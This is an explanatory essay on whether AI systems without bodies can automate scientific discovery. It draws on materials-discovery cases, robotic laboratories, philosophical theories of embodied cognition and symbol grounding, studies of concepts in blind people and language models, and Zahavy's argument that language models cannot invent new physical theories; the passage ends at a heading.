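# Does lacking a body limit how far AI can automate scientific discovery?

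## What would it mean for AI to be limited by having no body?

Automated scientific discovery is the use of machines to find scientific questions, propose answers and test them. Musslick, Bartlett and colleagues (2024), in *Automating the Practice of Science*, credit Adam, a robot that studied yeast genes, as the first fully automated machine to discover new scientific knowledge. Adam ran its own experiments, but much of the AI that scientists now use cannot, because it is software that works from text, images and data that people have recorded. Some philosophers and AI researchers argue that such a system can do only part of science, because it cannot see, touch or change the things it reasons about. Engineers who build robotic laboratories tend to treat the missing body as a component they can add. The dispute also matters for forecasts that AI will automate AI research, which people do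 mostly on computers.

A recent search for superconductors, materials that carry current without resistance below a critical temperature, makes the question concrete. Li, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Fusion of Large Atomic and Language Models to Accelerate Superconductor Discovery*, built ElementsClaw, which joins a language model to a second model that learned from 125 million atomic structures. In 28 hours of graphics-processor time, it screened 2.4 million crystals and picked out 68,000 likely superconductors. ElementsClaw could not make any of them. The researchers chose one, Zr3ScRe8, made it, checked its structure with X-rays and cooled it. It lost all resistance at 6 kelvin, while the predicted temperature was above 9 kelvin.

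Zr2VRe3, a candidate from an earlier round of the same project, was less successful. The team selected it for its high predicted critical temperature and synthesized the intended crystal. But a bulk superconductor shields most of its volume from a magnetic field, and this sample shielded only about 0.3%. Li and colleagues attribute this to magnetic vanadium atoms, whose effect the calculations behind the training data did not capture. That explanation is still a hypothesis, and Zr4VRe7, which the same team made with half the proportion of vanadium, does superconduct, at 3.5 kelvin. Someone would have to make more samples to find out how much vanadium is too much.

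### Records, instruments and robots

Embodiment means having sensors and effectors (grippers, pumps, valves) through which a system perceives and acts on the physical world, whether or not it looks like a person. In *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, a review of AI systems that take part in experiments, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) judge embodiment only by whether the workflow senses or acts through a physical interface, and they treat the ability to make decisions separately. A machine that dispenses liquids by a fixed script is therefore embodied, even though it doesn't adapt. A program can also adapt without a body, for example by picking the next experiment for a person to carry out.

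ElementsClaw is a disembodied AI that receives recorded data and has no sensors or effectors of its own. A model connected to instruments can steer a microscope or an X-ray diffractometer to the next spot, or set the concentrations in a flow reactor and read the built-in sensors as the chemicals go past. But it can sense and do only what those instruments allow, and a person may still have to prepare and load the sample.

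A robot that moves and handles things can do that preparation too. Xu and colleagues include in this category benches with robot arms, mobile robots that carry samples between stations, and rovers and underwater vehicles that travel to whatever they are measuring. *Embodied Science Agents* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-armed system that treated dyed wastewater through 15 rounds, with an optimisation program choosing each round's conditions from earlier results. The share of light that passed through the treated water rose from 82% to 99.7%, and the team reports that nobody intervened.

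Arguments about AI's lack of a body often leave out the possibility that a person does the experiment and types in the result. Li and colleagues worked much like this, using what they learned from their first syntheses to guide the search that led to Zr3ScRe8. A disembodied model can therefore get new data if somebody collects it. So a claim that AI "cannot" do some piece of science without a body is ambiguous until we know whether the AI is working alone or has people to do the physical work.

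### Which stages touch the physical world

*Embodied Science* (Zhuang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes discovery as a cycle of hypothesis, experimental design, physical execution, interpretation and revision. The superconductor search divides as follows, with the choice of problem added as a first step.

| Stage | In the superconductor search | Contact with the physical world |
|---|---|---|
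| Choosing a problem | Find new superconductors | None needed, though the bench can supply problems |
| Forming a hypothesis | This crystal will superconduct | None beyond existing records |
| Designing an experiment | Pick the compound, the synthesis and the tests | Indirect: the plan has to suit real materials and equipment |
| Carrying it out | Make the sample, cool it, measure it | Direct |
| Reading the result | Match the X-ray pattern to a structure | Through the recorded signal |
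| Revising | Keep the rhenium-rich framework, suspect the vanadium | None until the next experiment |

Only one row strictly requires hands or instruments, but work in the other rows can depend on them too. Alexander Fleming was not looking for an antibiotic when he noticed that mould had killed the bacteria in a contaminated dish, so his research problem came from work at the bench. A disembodied model could have drawn the same inference from a photograph, but only if someone had thought the spoiled dish worth photographing. Design can also depend on physical work. Chen and colleagues criticize language models for writing procedures that read well but fail physically, with stirring speeds that cause splashing or heating rates that destroy an intermediate product.

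Much of the work of interpreting an experimental result is data analysis, which can be done without a body but is limited by what was recorded. Microsoft's *MatterGen* (January 2025) describes a model that generates crystal structures on request. The researchers asked it for a material with a bulk modulus (resistance to compression) of 200 gigapascals, and a team in Shenzhen made the proposed compound, TaCr2O6, and measured 169. Microsoft presented it as a novel material. In *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, Juelsholt (2026) refitted the published X-ray data, without handling the sample, and concluded that it was a slightly chromium-rich version of a compound first described in 1971 and already in MatterGen's training data. A disembodied system could in principle have done the same. But Juelsholt could not be sure of his own figure for the composition, because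 the fit depended on details of the instrument that nobody had written down, and he suggested measuring the sample again.

Mathematics requires no laboratory work. Mathematicians test a proposed proof by checking its steps, which a computer can also do. Much of computer science is similar, because the object of study is a program and running it is the experiment. Zhuang and colleagues discuss AlphaEvolve, which refines programs by scoring how they run, and AI Scientist, which carries computational projects from the idea to the written paper. They consider it a weakness that both systems get feedback only from computation. That is a weakness in chemistry, but computational feedback is the right evidence for whether one algorithm is faster than another, so AI can complete that research cycle without a body.

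### The understanding, skill and measurement arguments

People commonly give three arguments that a body matters to scientific discovery, and each has to be tested against different evidence.

According to the understanding argument, AI without a body cannot form or grasp the concepts that new science needs. This argument is based on a family of philosophical theories that thinking itself depends on the body and its ways of acting. In *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, Krenn and Champion (2026) raise the related open question of whether the curiosity, surprise and wonder that drive scientists require some kinds of biological body. They note that emotions are known to occur only in living things.

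A disembodied model that introduced a new theoretical concept and could use it would count against the understanding argument. Krenn and Champion define "use" by a criterion from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks, on which scientists understand a phenomenon if they have a theory whose characteristic consequences they can recognise without doing the exact calculation. The criterion makes no reference to a body, so a machine could meet it. A useful invention would not be enough, because a disembodied program may produce one that nobody understands. Programs from Krenn's research have found more than a dozen designs for gravitational-wave detectors that are, on paper, more sensitive than existing ones, but after half a year of study the researchers still could not see why the designs worked.

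The skill argument holds that laboratory technique rests on tacit knowledge, which people use but have not put into words, or cannot, and which reading does not supply. Chen and colleagues give the example of chemists who learn from practice which change of colour marks the end of a reaction, or how a thick liquid drags in the pipette. They write that existing automated laboratories "think about experiments, but do not experience them". A robot that learned these skills by practising would not be a counterexample, because the argument says that they must be learned through practice. A model trained only on text would be evidence against the argument if it could write instructions that let novices succeed about as often as experts.

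Even if an AI had all the concepts and could describe every technique perfectly, the measurement argument would still apply, because some questions can be settled only by new physical observation or intervention, however good the reasoning. Zhuang and colleagues make a version of this argument when they warn that for systems with no experiments of their own "reasoning saturates without experimental grounding". The argument would be weaker if predictions from existing records were so regularly right, on questions people thought needed an experiment, that scientists stopped running the experiment. One correct prediction shows little. ElementsClaw rejected the compound HfZrRe as unstable, but Li and colleagues had to try making it, and see it separate into different phases, to know that the rejection was right.

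Keeping the three apart matters because a striking result on one is easily taken as an answer to all of them. Building a robot with excellent hands would not show whether an AI can understand concepts without a body. If a language model produced a major new theory of superconductivity, that would badly damage the understanding argument, but someone would still have to cool the samples to test the theory.

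### Never, not yet, or only at a price

"AI cannot do this" may mean that it never will, that it can do so only more slowly or at greater cost, or that it cannot do so yet. These claims lead to very different forecasts, and writers on both sides switch between them.

Limits on what AI could ever do are rare, and some have nothing to do with bodies. Musslick and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that finding the true theory in cognitive science may be computationally intractable in principle, even with unlimited data. If so, human scientists face the same obstacle, and having a body would not remove it. An impossibility is due to lacking a body only if having one would help. The understanding argument, in its strong form, implies an impossibility of this kind. The measurement argument does too, but only for a disembodied system working alone on questions that existing records do not settle.

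If the same system has instruments, or a chemist to help it, the measurement argument becomes a claim about time and money, though both can still be prohibitive. According to *AI4X Roadmap* (2025), Google DeepMind's GNoME model predicted 2.2 million presumably new crystals, of which about 380,000 are theoretically stable, and making any one of them can take months. A laboratory that made one a month would need more than 30,000 years to make all the stable ones. Nobody would want to make them all, so the practical question is how well a model can choose which to make. Musslick and colleagues also note that automated hardware often costs millions of dollars and that little of it carries over from one field to another.

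"Not yet" is the hardest of these to argue about, because the evidence ages quickly. In Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench*, a start-up's test of seven language models from mid-2026, the models searched for electrical insulators that conduct heat well enough to cool stacked computer chips. By calculation they found more than 500 new materials. Each had to come with a recipe, and of all the recipes exactly one was, in the graders' terms, plausible enough to attempt. (The grader was itself a language model, working from a marking scheme that human experts had written and checked.)

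The most common fault in the rejected recipes was that they offered no reasonable route to the desired crystal phase. That is a mistake in the chemistry, made before any physical work begins, and a model might learn to avoid it from better records of what has failed. The result is therefore weaker support for the skill argument than it looks, though knowledge gained by touch may be part of the explanation. Developers have also released stronger models since. Musslick and colleagues wrote in 2024 that how far the automation of science will go is "an open empirical question", and they named four things that make a scientific task hard to automate: poor inputs, heavy computation, vague goals and difficult hardware. Only the last is directly about bodies. On hardware, they cite Moravec's paradox, the observation that movement and perception are often harder for machines than abstract reasoning.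 This is a reason to expect automated lab work to arrive later than automated planning, but not a reason to think it will never arrive.

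## Why do embodied and enactive theories hold that thinking needs a body?

The understanding argument draws on a family of views called embodied cognition. Most people who developed these views wanted to explain human and animal minds, and many wrote long before language models existed, so it is not obvious how much the views imply about AI. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, separates a strong thesis, that all thinking consists partly of processes involving the body, from a weak one, that some thinking does. The weak thesis is plausible and is compatible with a disembodied AI doing physics. The strong thesis would rule that out, but it needs a much better argument.

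### Dreyfus and the problem of relevance

The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972, when AI programs mostly applied explicit rules to explicit facts. He objected that almost any fact can matter in some situation, so a program needs a way to tell which facts matter now. If it uses another rule for this, it needs a further rule for when to apply that one, and so on without end. People avoid this regress because they do not start from neutral facts. Someone in a burning room sees the window as a way out because she has a body that could climb through it and a reason to leave. Dreyfus thought most everyday intelligence was like this, a trained readiness to respond that he later called skilful coping.

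Dreyfus argues that a program without a body will not behave intelligently, because intelligent behaviour requires a sense of relevance, which rules cannot supply and which human beings get from their bodily skills and needs. He gives good reasons to think that hand-written rules fail and that bodies succeed, but his conclusion does not quite follow, since something else might succeed too. Language models are a candidate. They learn from a vast amount of text what people treat as important in different situations, without anyone writing rules of relevance for them.

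Durt, Froese and Fuchs deny that language models have mental capacities. But they accept that much of meaning lies in common patterns of language use, which a model can capture, and they think Dreyfus's problem of common sense needs revising now that models do so well. Chalmers cites work in which brief extra training adapts a text model's internal representations to controlling a body. He suggests that, on one interpretation, training on text had already given the model much of the background that Dreyfus thought it would lack. A language model still can't ride a bicycle, but that is a lack of know-how, which Michael Polanyi and Harry Collins discuss in their work on tacit knowledge. It supports the claim that skill needs a body more than the claim that understanding does.

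### Enactivism and what is at stake for an organism

Enactivism takes its name from *The Embodied Mind* (1991), in which Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch reject the idea that perception copies a ready-made world. An animal's movements determine what it perceives next, and its perceptions guide its movements. They hold that more abstract thinking grows out of such loops. Colour is one of their main examples. Light has wavelengths whether or not anyone is looking, but the colours an animal sees depend on its eyes and nervous system, so bees, pigeons and people see different colours in the same meadow.

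They also cite an experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein, who raised kittens in the dark and let them see only while in a harness. One kitten walked, pulling a carriage carrying another, so the two had much the same view. After a few weeks, the kittens that had walked behaved normally, while the ones that had ridden bumped into things and fell off edges.

The kitten experiments are good evidence that, at least in cats, seeing develops through an animal's own movement. Enactivists draw a much wider conclusion. They hold that cognition is an agent's making sense of its surroundings, and that things make sense only to an agent for which they can go well or badly. On their view, only a living system is such an agent, because it has to keep producing and repairing itself to exist, so a computer program has no cognition. Jaeger (2023) argues similarly in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic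 Mimicry* that living systems manufacture themselves and can therefore set their own goals, while algorithms cannot. The experiments do little to support the enactivist conclusion, which depends mostly on how cognition is defined. Anyone who accepts the definition has to say that a program that finds a new drug does so without cognition, though the drug may still cure people.

Chemero (2023), in *LLMs differ from human cognition because they are not embodied*, applies this line of thought to language models. He concludes that they cannot replace all scientific theories of cognition, because those theories must deal with humans as embodied, social animals. In the University of Cincinnati's article for general readers, *AI not intelligent like its maker* (2023), he attributes the difference to caring: people are committed to their own survival, and models "don't give a damn". But this is a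 claim about human minds. Chemero opens his own article by defining intelligence as the ability to solve complex and cognitively demanding problems, and says computers have clearly been intelligent in this sense for years.

In *Large Models of What?*, Birhane and McGann (2024) take an enactive view of language. They object to confusing tools' imitation of linguistic activity with people's precarious, embodied participation in it. Their objection is to what the tools are, so it would hold even if everything the tools produced were true.

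### Symbol grounding and the Chinese dictionary

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, starts from the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment. Searle imagined carrying out a computer program by hand. He would receive Chinese characters and follow rules based only on their shapes to produce replies that a Chinese speaker would accept as sensible. He could do this without understanding Chinese, so he concluded that a computer running the same program wouldn't understand it either.

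Harnad, a psychologist, asks readers to imagine learning Chinese from a dictionary that is entirely in Chinese. An adult who speaks another language would find this very hard, though codebreakers have managed something like it with ancient scripts because they had a first language and knew the world. Someone learning Chinese as a first language this way would go from one meaningless character to the next forever. Harnad thinks a purely symbolic AI program is in the same position, because its symbols lead only to other symbols. Definitions alone cannot give symbols their meaning, so at least some symbols need a link to the world that is not a definition. Philosophers and AI researchers call this link grounding.

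He proposes that the senses provide it. A system would first keep copies of what its sensors register, which is enough to tell that two horses look different. It would then learn which features separate horses from everything else, probably with a neural network, and attach the name "horse" to that detector. After that, it could learn many other words from definitions. A system that can recognise horses and stripes can learn that a zebra is a striped horse, and pick one out the first time it sees one. So only part of the vocabulary needs to be grounded directly. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) treats a dictionary as a network of words to work out how large that part has to be.

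Harnad concludes that a system needs sensors, and perhaps some way of interacting with what they detect, and a machine could have both. Searle would not accept this solution. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) explains that, in his view, cameras and microphones give the Chinese room "just more Chinese". Searle's argument is therefore no reason to give an AI a body.

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Mollo and Millière, 2023) takes up the same problem for language models, which work with long lists of numbers instead of discrete symbols. According to the summary in *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), Mollo and Millière argue that replacing symbols with numbers does not help in itself. They distinguish five kinds of grounding and think the central one is referential grounding, which a system has when its internal states are about things in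 the world. A system can gain this through the right causal history. People who had dealings with horses wrote about them, and that writing shaped the model, so horses indirectly shaped the model's states for "horse". Training on human feedback can strengthen the link, because raters who check answers for accuracy reinforce the states that track the facts. Mollo and Millière hold that some models can refer even without such feedback, in limited domains. They leave open whether any of this amounts to understanding.

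Chalmers points out that people rely on the same mechanism. Few people who can think about Barack Obama have met him. They learned his name from others, whose use of it traces back to him. Rhenium, the metal in the superconductors that ElementsClaw proposed, is a similar case. A model's word for rhenium refers to the metal because chemists who had handled it wrote the records, and that is enough for the model to make a prediction about rhenium that a laboratory can test.

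In *Language writ large* (2025), a dialogue with ChatGPT, Harnad still describes language models as completely lacking sensorimotor grounding, and he tries to explain their success by constraints inherent in human language at scale. In 1990 he had suggested that symbolic AI might have achieved so little because it lacked grounding. Ungrounded systems now achieve a great deal, so the grounding problem is no longer a reason to expect them to perform badly and has become a question about whether their words mean anything to them.

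### Engine blocks and coconuts

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) make the argument that bears most directly on discovery, because it concerns novelty. In *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, they argue that no algorithm can find and exploit a truly new affordance, meaning an opportunity or obstacle that surroundings present to an agent with goals. An engine block, for example, belongs in a car, but it can also serve as a paperweight or a wine rack, and its corners can crack a coconut. Nobody can list all its uses in advance or deduce one use from another. An algorithm, they argue, works by deduction within categories that its designers fixed, explicitly or implicitly, so it can recombine those categories but never go beyond them. Spotting a new use also depends on wanting something, and in their view only a self-maintaining organism can want anything. They conclude that general intelligence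 is impossible for AI as people currently build it.

Roli and colleagues argue that a robot body would not help an AI find new uses for objects. They imagine a robot that has to open a coconut and has only an engine block to work with. Random movements might reveal that the block is hard and sharp, but the robot cannot tell that these properties matter and that the block's sliding to the left does not. If the solution takes several such discoveries, none of which follows from the others, the robot gets no sign that it is making progress until the coconut breaks.

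The premise about deduction is the weak one. A computer carries out its program in determinate steps, but those steps can add up to guesses, generalisations and searches whose results nobody put in. Roli and colleagues anticipate part of this reply, granting that nobody explicitly fixes a neural network's categories but arguing that the choice of training data and objective fixes them implicitly. But if a system has learned from a large share of what people have written, the categories fixed this way cover so much that they hardly limit it. Roli and colleagues also say that no AI's actions arise from the history of its own internal organisation. A commenter in the LessWrong forum discussion *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World* replies that a language model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are such a history.

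Mathematics is a hard case for Roli and colleagues. They quote Andrew Wiles, who compared the search for his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem to stumbling around dark rooms until he found the light switch, and they say that this kind of insight is not algorithmic. But they also say that all mathematical proofs have a deductive structure, and a program that checked every possible formal proof in order of length would eventually reach any given proof. So an algorithm's limitation might be the time it needs to find a proof, which better methods can reduce, or an inability to identify the theorem as worth proving.

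### Could anything think without a body?

To test the strong thesis, Chalmers describes a pure thinker, a being that thinks but has no mental images and has never been able to sense anything, including its own body. The philosopher Avicenna imagined a similar case in the eleventh century, in which a man created floating in the air, with his sight covered and his limbs apart, would still be sure that he existed. Chalmers begins with a being that thinks only about arithmetic. Such a being seems conceivable, and he holds that what seems conceivable is possible unless there is a reason to think otherwise.

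Chalmers then considers what could make a pure thinker impossible. It would be impossible if all concepts consisted partly of sensory material, or if all thinking involved bodily or motor processes. In each case he finds that the evidence favours only the weaker thesis, that this is true of some concepts or some thinking. The concept of red plausibly has sensory content, for example, but the concept of two much less plausibly does. Chalmers calls these arguments far from conclusive, and he allows that research might yet reveal some hidden essence of thought that ties it to sensing. Nobody has observed a pure thinker, and he thinks that a human with no senses from birth would very probably never develop the ability to think. His case rests on what people can conceive, and a committed enactivist could deny that a pure thinker is conceivable.

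A pure thinker could not fully grasp concepts such as red, loud, painful, walking or dancing, and its concept of space would be mathematical. But it could think about causes and laws, and it could form hypotheses about lawful relations between quantities, which make up a good part of a physical theory. It would have trouble finding out which hypotheses were true, because it would have no data unless it could observe its own thoughts. If it could also read and write, it would gain access to other people's reports, and Chalmers considers this kind of thinker the best parallel to a language model. Such a thinker depends on others for its facts, which is the limit that the measurement argument describes.

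The theories disagree about whether a robot body would make up for what a disembodied AI lacks.

| Argument | What the AI lacks | Would a robot body supply it? | What the conclusion covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | A sense of what matters in a situation | Perhaps, if the robot learned by coping | Programs that follow explicit rules |
| Enactivism | A life to maintain | No, unless the robot were also self-maintaining | All cognition, by definition |
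| Chinese Room | Understanding of its symbols | No | All computer programs |
| Symbol grounding | A link from symbols to things | Yes | Purely symbolic systems |
| New uses for things | Goals of its own | No | All algorithms |
| Caring | A stake in the world | Not without something to care about | How human minds work |

Only the symbol grounding argument, and on a generous reading the relevance argument, implies that sensors and effectors are what AI is missing. If the Chinese Room argument is sound, a robotic laboratory understands no more than a chatbot does, but the two-armed robot still cleaned the dyed wastewater.

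### What people blind from birth know about appearance

If people could form a concept only through the matching sense, those who have never seen should have poor concepts of visible things. Colour is an especially strong test because only sight gives access to it. According to *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, blind people know that red is closer to orange than to green, and they can make causal inferences about colours. *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* (2025) cites work in which blind and sighted adults gave virtually indistinguishable judgments of how similar words such as "sparkle" and "glimpse" are in meaning. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people who lost their sight early also judge red to be heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people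 do.

Blind and sighted people's conceptual knowledge does not match perfectly. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* (2025) describes a study by Kim and colleagues in which both groups ranked elephants and rhinos as larger than bears and cows, but only sighted participants ranked bears as larger than cows. It also describes a study by Connolly and colleagues in which most blind participants named the colours of fruit and vegetables accurately but did not use colour to sort the same foods into groups. Knowledge seems to diverge most about animals. *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* compared 21 adults blind from birth with 22 sighted adults and found the least agreement about birds, although the blind participants' brains showed the same kind of specialisation for "visual" concepts.

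A likely explanation is that people learn from conversation what others bother to mention. *Adjectives improve color perception in visually impaired people* (2026) notes that blind and sighted people agree more about the colours of bananas and stop signs than about those of artefacts whose colour has no function. People often say that stop signs are red but rarely mention that a bear is bigger than a cow. Somebody could learn which animal is bigger by looking up their weights, without seeing either one.

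These studies support the view that words can replace most of what one sense provides, in people who have the other senses. They don't show that thinking is possible without a body, because blind people have touch, hearing and smell, move around, and learned language in the company of others. Language models trained only on text are a more extreme case.

### How language models rate flowers

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, used two large sets of word ratings from earlier psychological research. In one, 829 people rated words on qualities such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to picture they are. In the other, 3,500 people rated how much they experience what a word refers to through each of six senses, including the sense of the body's inner state, and through actions of each of five body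 parts. For "flower", raters would say how much they experience it by smelling and how much by moving the torso.

The researchers asked four models from 2023 the same questions: GPT-3.5 and PaLM, trained on text, and GPT-4 and Gemini, trained on text and images. The models kept replying that they had no body to experience anything with, so the researchers reworded the question to ask about human experience. They then checked, for each model and each quality, whether the model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with one another.

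The models did as well as another person in 16 of 28 comparisons on the seven qualities that do not refer to a sense or a movement, compared with 4 of 24 on the senses and 2 of 20 on movement. All six successes on the senses and movement came from GPT-4, which also matched people on all seven of the other qualities. It improved most over GPT-3.5 where a quality is closely tied to vision. Xu, Peng and colleagues take this as a sign that training on images helped, but the companies have not published enough about the models to rule out other causes.

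The study is good evidence for the weak thesis. It is less clear why movement came out worst. The researchers suggest either that writers seldom describe the bodily side of actions or that such knowledge depends on having a body. Better records would solve the problem only if the first explanation is right.

In *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) gave a language model more human data but no body. They further trained GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, on human sense and movement ratings for 2,358 English words, then compared how the model and human raters arranged 1,572 concepts by similarity. The correlation between the two arrangements rose from 0.19 to 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement. A version trained on Dutch ratings reached 0.58 on the English words. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but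 the model's match with humans on movement also improved, from about 0.11 to 0.35.

So training on written ratings for fewer than 2,400 words closed much of the gap. It is doubtful whether the model gained anything like a feel for the concepts. When Wu and colleagues trained it on similar material written as questions and answers, it improved little on the rating task, which suggests that some of the earlier improvement came from learning how to give ratings.

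Agreement with human ratings is also a strange measure of scientific ability. A model could wrongly rate how strongly people experience a flower through their hands and still give accurate information about its pollinators, its genome and the chemistry of its scent. Pavlick (2023), in *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, proposes looking for measurable differences between systems with and without grounding, because without such differences there is little basis for saying that grounding matters to the question. Chalmers describes work by Pavlick and others in which models trained on text about colours arranged the colours in nearly the same pattern as models also trained on images.

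### From human-like understanding to correct results

Unlike most embodied theorists, Florian writes about scientific research itself, in *Why it is important to build robots capable of doing science*. He holds that a symbol's meaning is limited to the perceptions, actions and emotions a person associates with it. In his view, scientists understand things they cannot perceive by projecting onto them structures they know from handling ordinary objects. To explain why water freezes, for example, they picture molecules as small things settling into orderly rows. An artificial scientist would therefore need sensors and effectors to acquire such structures. Florian expects that robots with other senses could form concepts that humans cannot, and might find quantum mechanics as easy as people find classical mechanics.

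He also allows that once a robot had learned enough of the structure of its environment, it could continue doing science "offline". If that is right, the body is needed as a source of structure, and the question is whether written records could also provide it. Most chemistry textbooks, for example, include the picture of molecules in rows.

Most of the other theorists claim only that machines lack human understanding. Concluding that machines cannot produce a correct scientific result requires a further premise, that only human-like understanding leads to correct results in the field concerned. The theorists seldom argue for this premise, and some of what they write counts against it. Chemero grants that computers solve demanding problems. Roli and colleagues discuss the objection that observers may be unable to tell a sophisticated algorithm from a true agent, in which case their argument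 "may be of no practical importance". They call this objection "quite serious" and reply that their account explains more about living things. That may well be true, but it leaves open what the algorithm could discover.

The failures and successes already described do not support the premise either. The vanadium compound from the superconductor search probably fell short because the calculations had missed its magnetism, which no chemist would have felt by handling the powder. Krenn's detector designs perform well in theory, even though the researchers could not understand why.

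A defender of the premise would need to find a scientific problem on which well-informed disembodied systems keep failing, and show that they fail because they lack a bodily concept rather than a measurement. The AI researcher Tom Zahavy thinks that inventing a fundamentally new theory is such a problem, citing Einstein as his example.

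## Does inventing a new theory require bodily experience?

In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) argues that a large language model (LLM) could plausibly derive general relativity from Einstein's starting assumptions, but could not have invented those assumptions. Zahavy works at Google DeepMind and took part in AlphaProof, a system that proves mathematical theorems, so he is not sceptical of machine reasoning in general. He thinks that a new physical theory can begin with an imagined physical experience, which a model trained on text cannot have. His argument is easier to test than most arguments about embodiment because he names something that a disembodied system should be unable to do.

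### From experience to axioms

Zahavy starts from a diagram that Einstein drew in a letter to his friend Maurice Solovine, which *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) dates to 1952. Sense experience, E, is at the bottom, and the axioms, A, which are the basic assumptions of a theory, are above it. Einstein held that no logical path leads from E to A, so the scientist has to make an intuitive jump, J. The scientist then deduces particular consequences, S, from the axioms and compares them with experience.

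Zahavy uses a scheme from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce to identify the kind of reasoning in the jump. Peirce described inferences in terms of a rule, a case and a result, using a bag of beans as his example.

| Inference | What you know | What you infer |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | All the beans in this bag are white, and these beans came from it | These beans are white |
| Induction | These beans came from this bag, and they are white | All the beans in this bag are white |
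| Abduction | All the beans in this bag are white, and these beans are white | These beans came from this bag |

Only deduction guarantees its conclusion. Abduction is a guess at an explanation, which may be wrong. Zahavy thinks AI has mastered induction and is quickly mastering deduction, but lacks a mechanism for abduction.

Astronomers had used abduction before Einstein. Uranus did not move quite as Newton's law predicted, so they inferred that an unseen planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 they found Neptune. When Mercury's orbit also differed slightly from the prediction, they reasoned the same way and proposed a planet close to the Sun, Vulcan, which does not exist. In both cases they kept the rule (Newton's law) and guessed a new case (another planet), whereas Einstein's explanation of Mercury's orbit required a new rule. In the bean example, abduction infers a case and leaves the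 rule alone, but Zahavy's definition also covers guessing a new rule to explain a surprising result. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) takes up his question for mathematics and concludes that none of the three inferences alone explains where new content comes from.

### Why Newton's theory left so little error

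Zahavy opposes the view that discovery is a form of data compression, a view he associates with the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber. On this view, a scientist looks for the shortest rule that accounts for the observations, so a good enough pattern-finder should eventually reach general relativity. Zahavy replies that the observations available by 1907 gave little reason to look for a new rule.

Newton's theory gives every object two masses. The inertial mass, *m*, measures how hard the object is to accelerate, and the gravitational mass, *M*, measures how strongly gravity pulls on it. A falling object obeys *ma = Mg*, so its acceleration is *a = (M/m)g*. If the two masses are always equal, everything falls at the same rate. Newton confirmed the equality with pendulums to about one part in a thousand, and by Einstein's time Loránd Eötvös had reached one part in a billion. Mercury's orbit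 was the only known anomaly in Newton's theory.

A machine-learning system improves by reducing its errors, and one trained to predict the planets' motions would have had almost none to reduce. Zahavy adds that it might have kept Newton's theory and added a hypothetical planet, Vulcan, because curved spacetime makes the mathematics much more complicated before it makes anything simpler. The evidence that did most to convince other physicists, such as Arthur Eddington's 1919 measurement of starlight bending near the Sun, came after Einstein had finished general relativity.

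Zahavy is right that prediction errors alone would not have led to general relativity. But a researcher or a program can also look for conflicts between theories and for facts that a theory leaves unexplained. Einstein was bothered that Newton's gravity acts instantly at any distance, while the newer physics of electricity and light described fields that take time to spread. Zahavy thinks an AI that searched the literature for inconsistencies could plausibly find a conflict of this kind. Another clue was that inertial and gravitational mass are equal. Newton's theory allows this but doesn't explain it, and Einstein called it "uncommonly peculiar". Both clues were in writing, so a reader without a body could have found them.

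Zahavy also concedes that AI could do much of the work that followed. In 1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann considered nearly the right equations but rejected them, because they wrongly believed that the equations failed to reproduce Newton's law for weak gravity. Einstein took two years to correct the mistake. Zahavy thinks current systems could in theory find such an error by testing which assumptions to drop, but he thinks they could not come up with the assumption that gravity and acceleration are equivalent.

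### The falling observer and the elevator

In 1907, while writing a review article on relativity, Einstein realized that a person falling from a roof would feel no gravity. He later called this the happiest thought of his life. In another version, a physicist stands in a closed elevator that accelerates through empty space. When the physicist releases several objects, they seem to fall together, whatever they are made of, because the floor accelerates toward them. To the physicist, this is just like standing on Earth. Einstein concluded that a uniform gravitational field and a steady acceleration have the same physical effects within a small region, which is the equivalence principle.

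Zahavy calls Einstein's elevator thought experiment manipulative abduction, the philosopher Lorenzo Magnani's term for forming hypotheses by manipulating something, in this case a mental model. He argues that Einstein remembered what gravity feels like, imagined what the accelerating elevator would feel like, and recognised that the two feelings were the same. A language model has only the words for these feelings, so the grounding problem applies here too.

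Zahavy's remedy is a world model, a learned simulator that predicts what happens when an agent acts. He contrasts two Google DeepMind systems. Veo generates videos in which apples fall because apples in its training videos usually do. Genie lets an agent act within the generated scene, so an AI could, in principle, cut the elevator cable and observe what follows. He expects later versions with consistent physics to serve as a "synthetic laboratory". If he is right, AI needs simulated experience to invent theories, but it does not need sensors or effectors in the physical world.

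Zahavy limits the proposal to the physical sciences. He thinks mathematics and computer science also require a jump, but one that explores abstract structures, so AI's recent proofs are not direct counterexamples to his claim about physics.

The paper later became a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, titled *Position: LLMs can't jump*. The abstract is identical, including the claim that language models are "structurally incapable" of the jump. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, Zahavy accepts that models can do ordinary abduction, such as matching symptoms to a known disease, and denies only that they can invent a cause that has not yet been described. He does not draw this distinction in the version he archived in January, so he probably revised the argument while keeping its conclusion.

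The narrower claim is harder to refute. *The Socratic PAUSE* describes Zahavy's limit as still under debate because laboratories have confirmed predictions from hypotheses that Google's Co-Scientist system produced. But if those hypotheses combined known kinds of cause, as a diagnosis does, Zahavy can accept them all without giving up the limit.

### Did Einstein need to feel anything?

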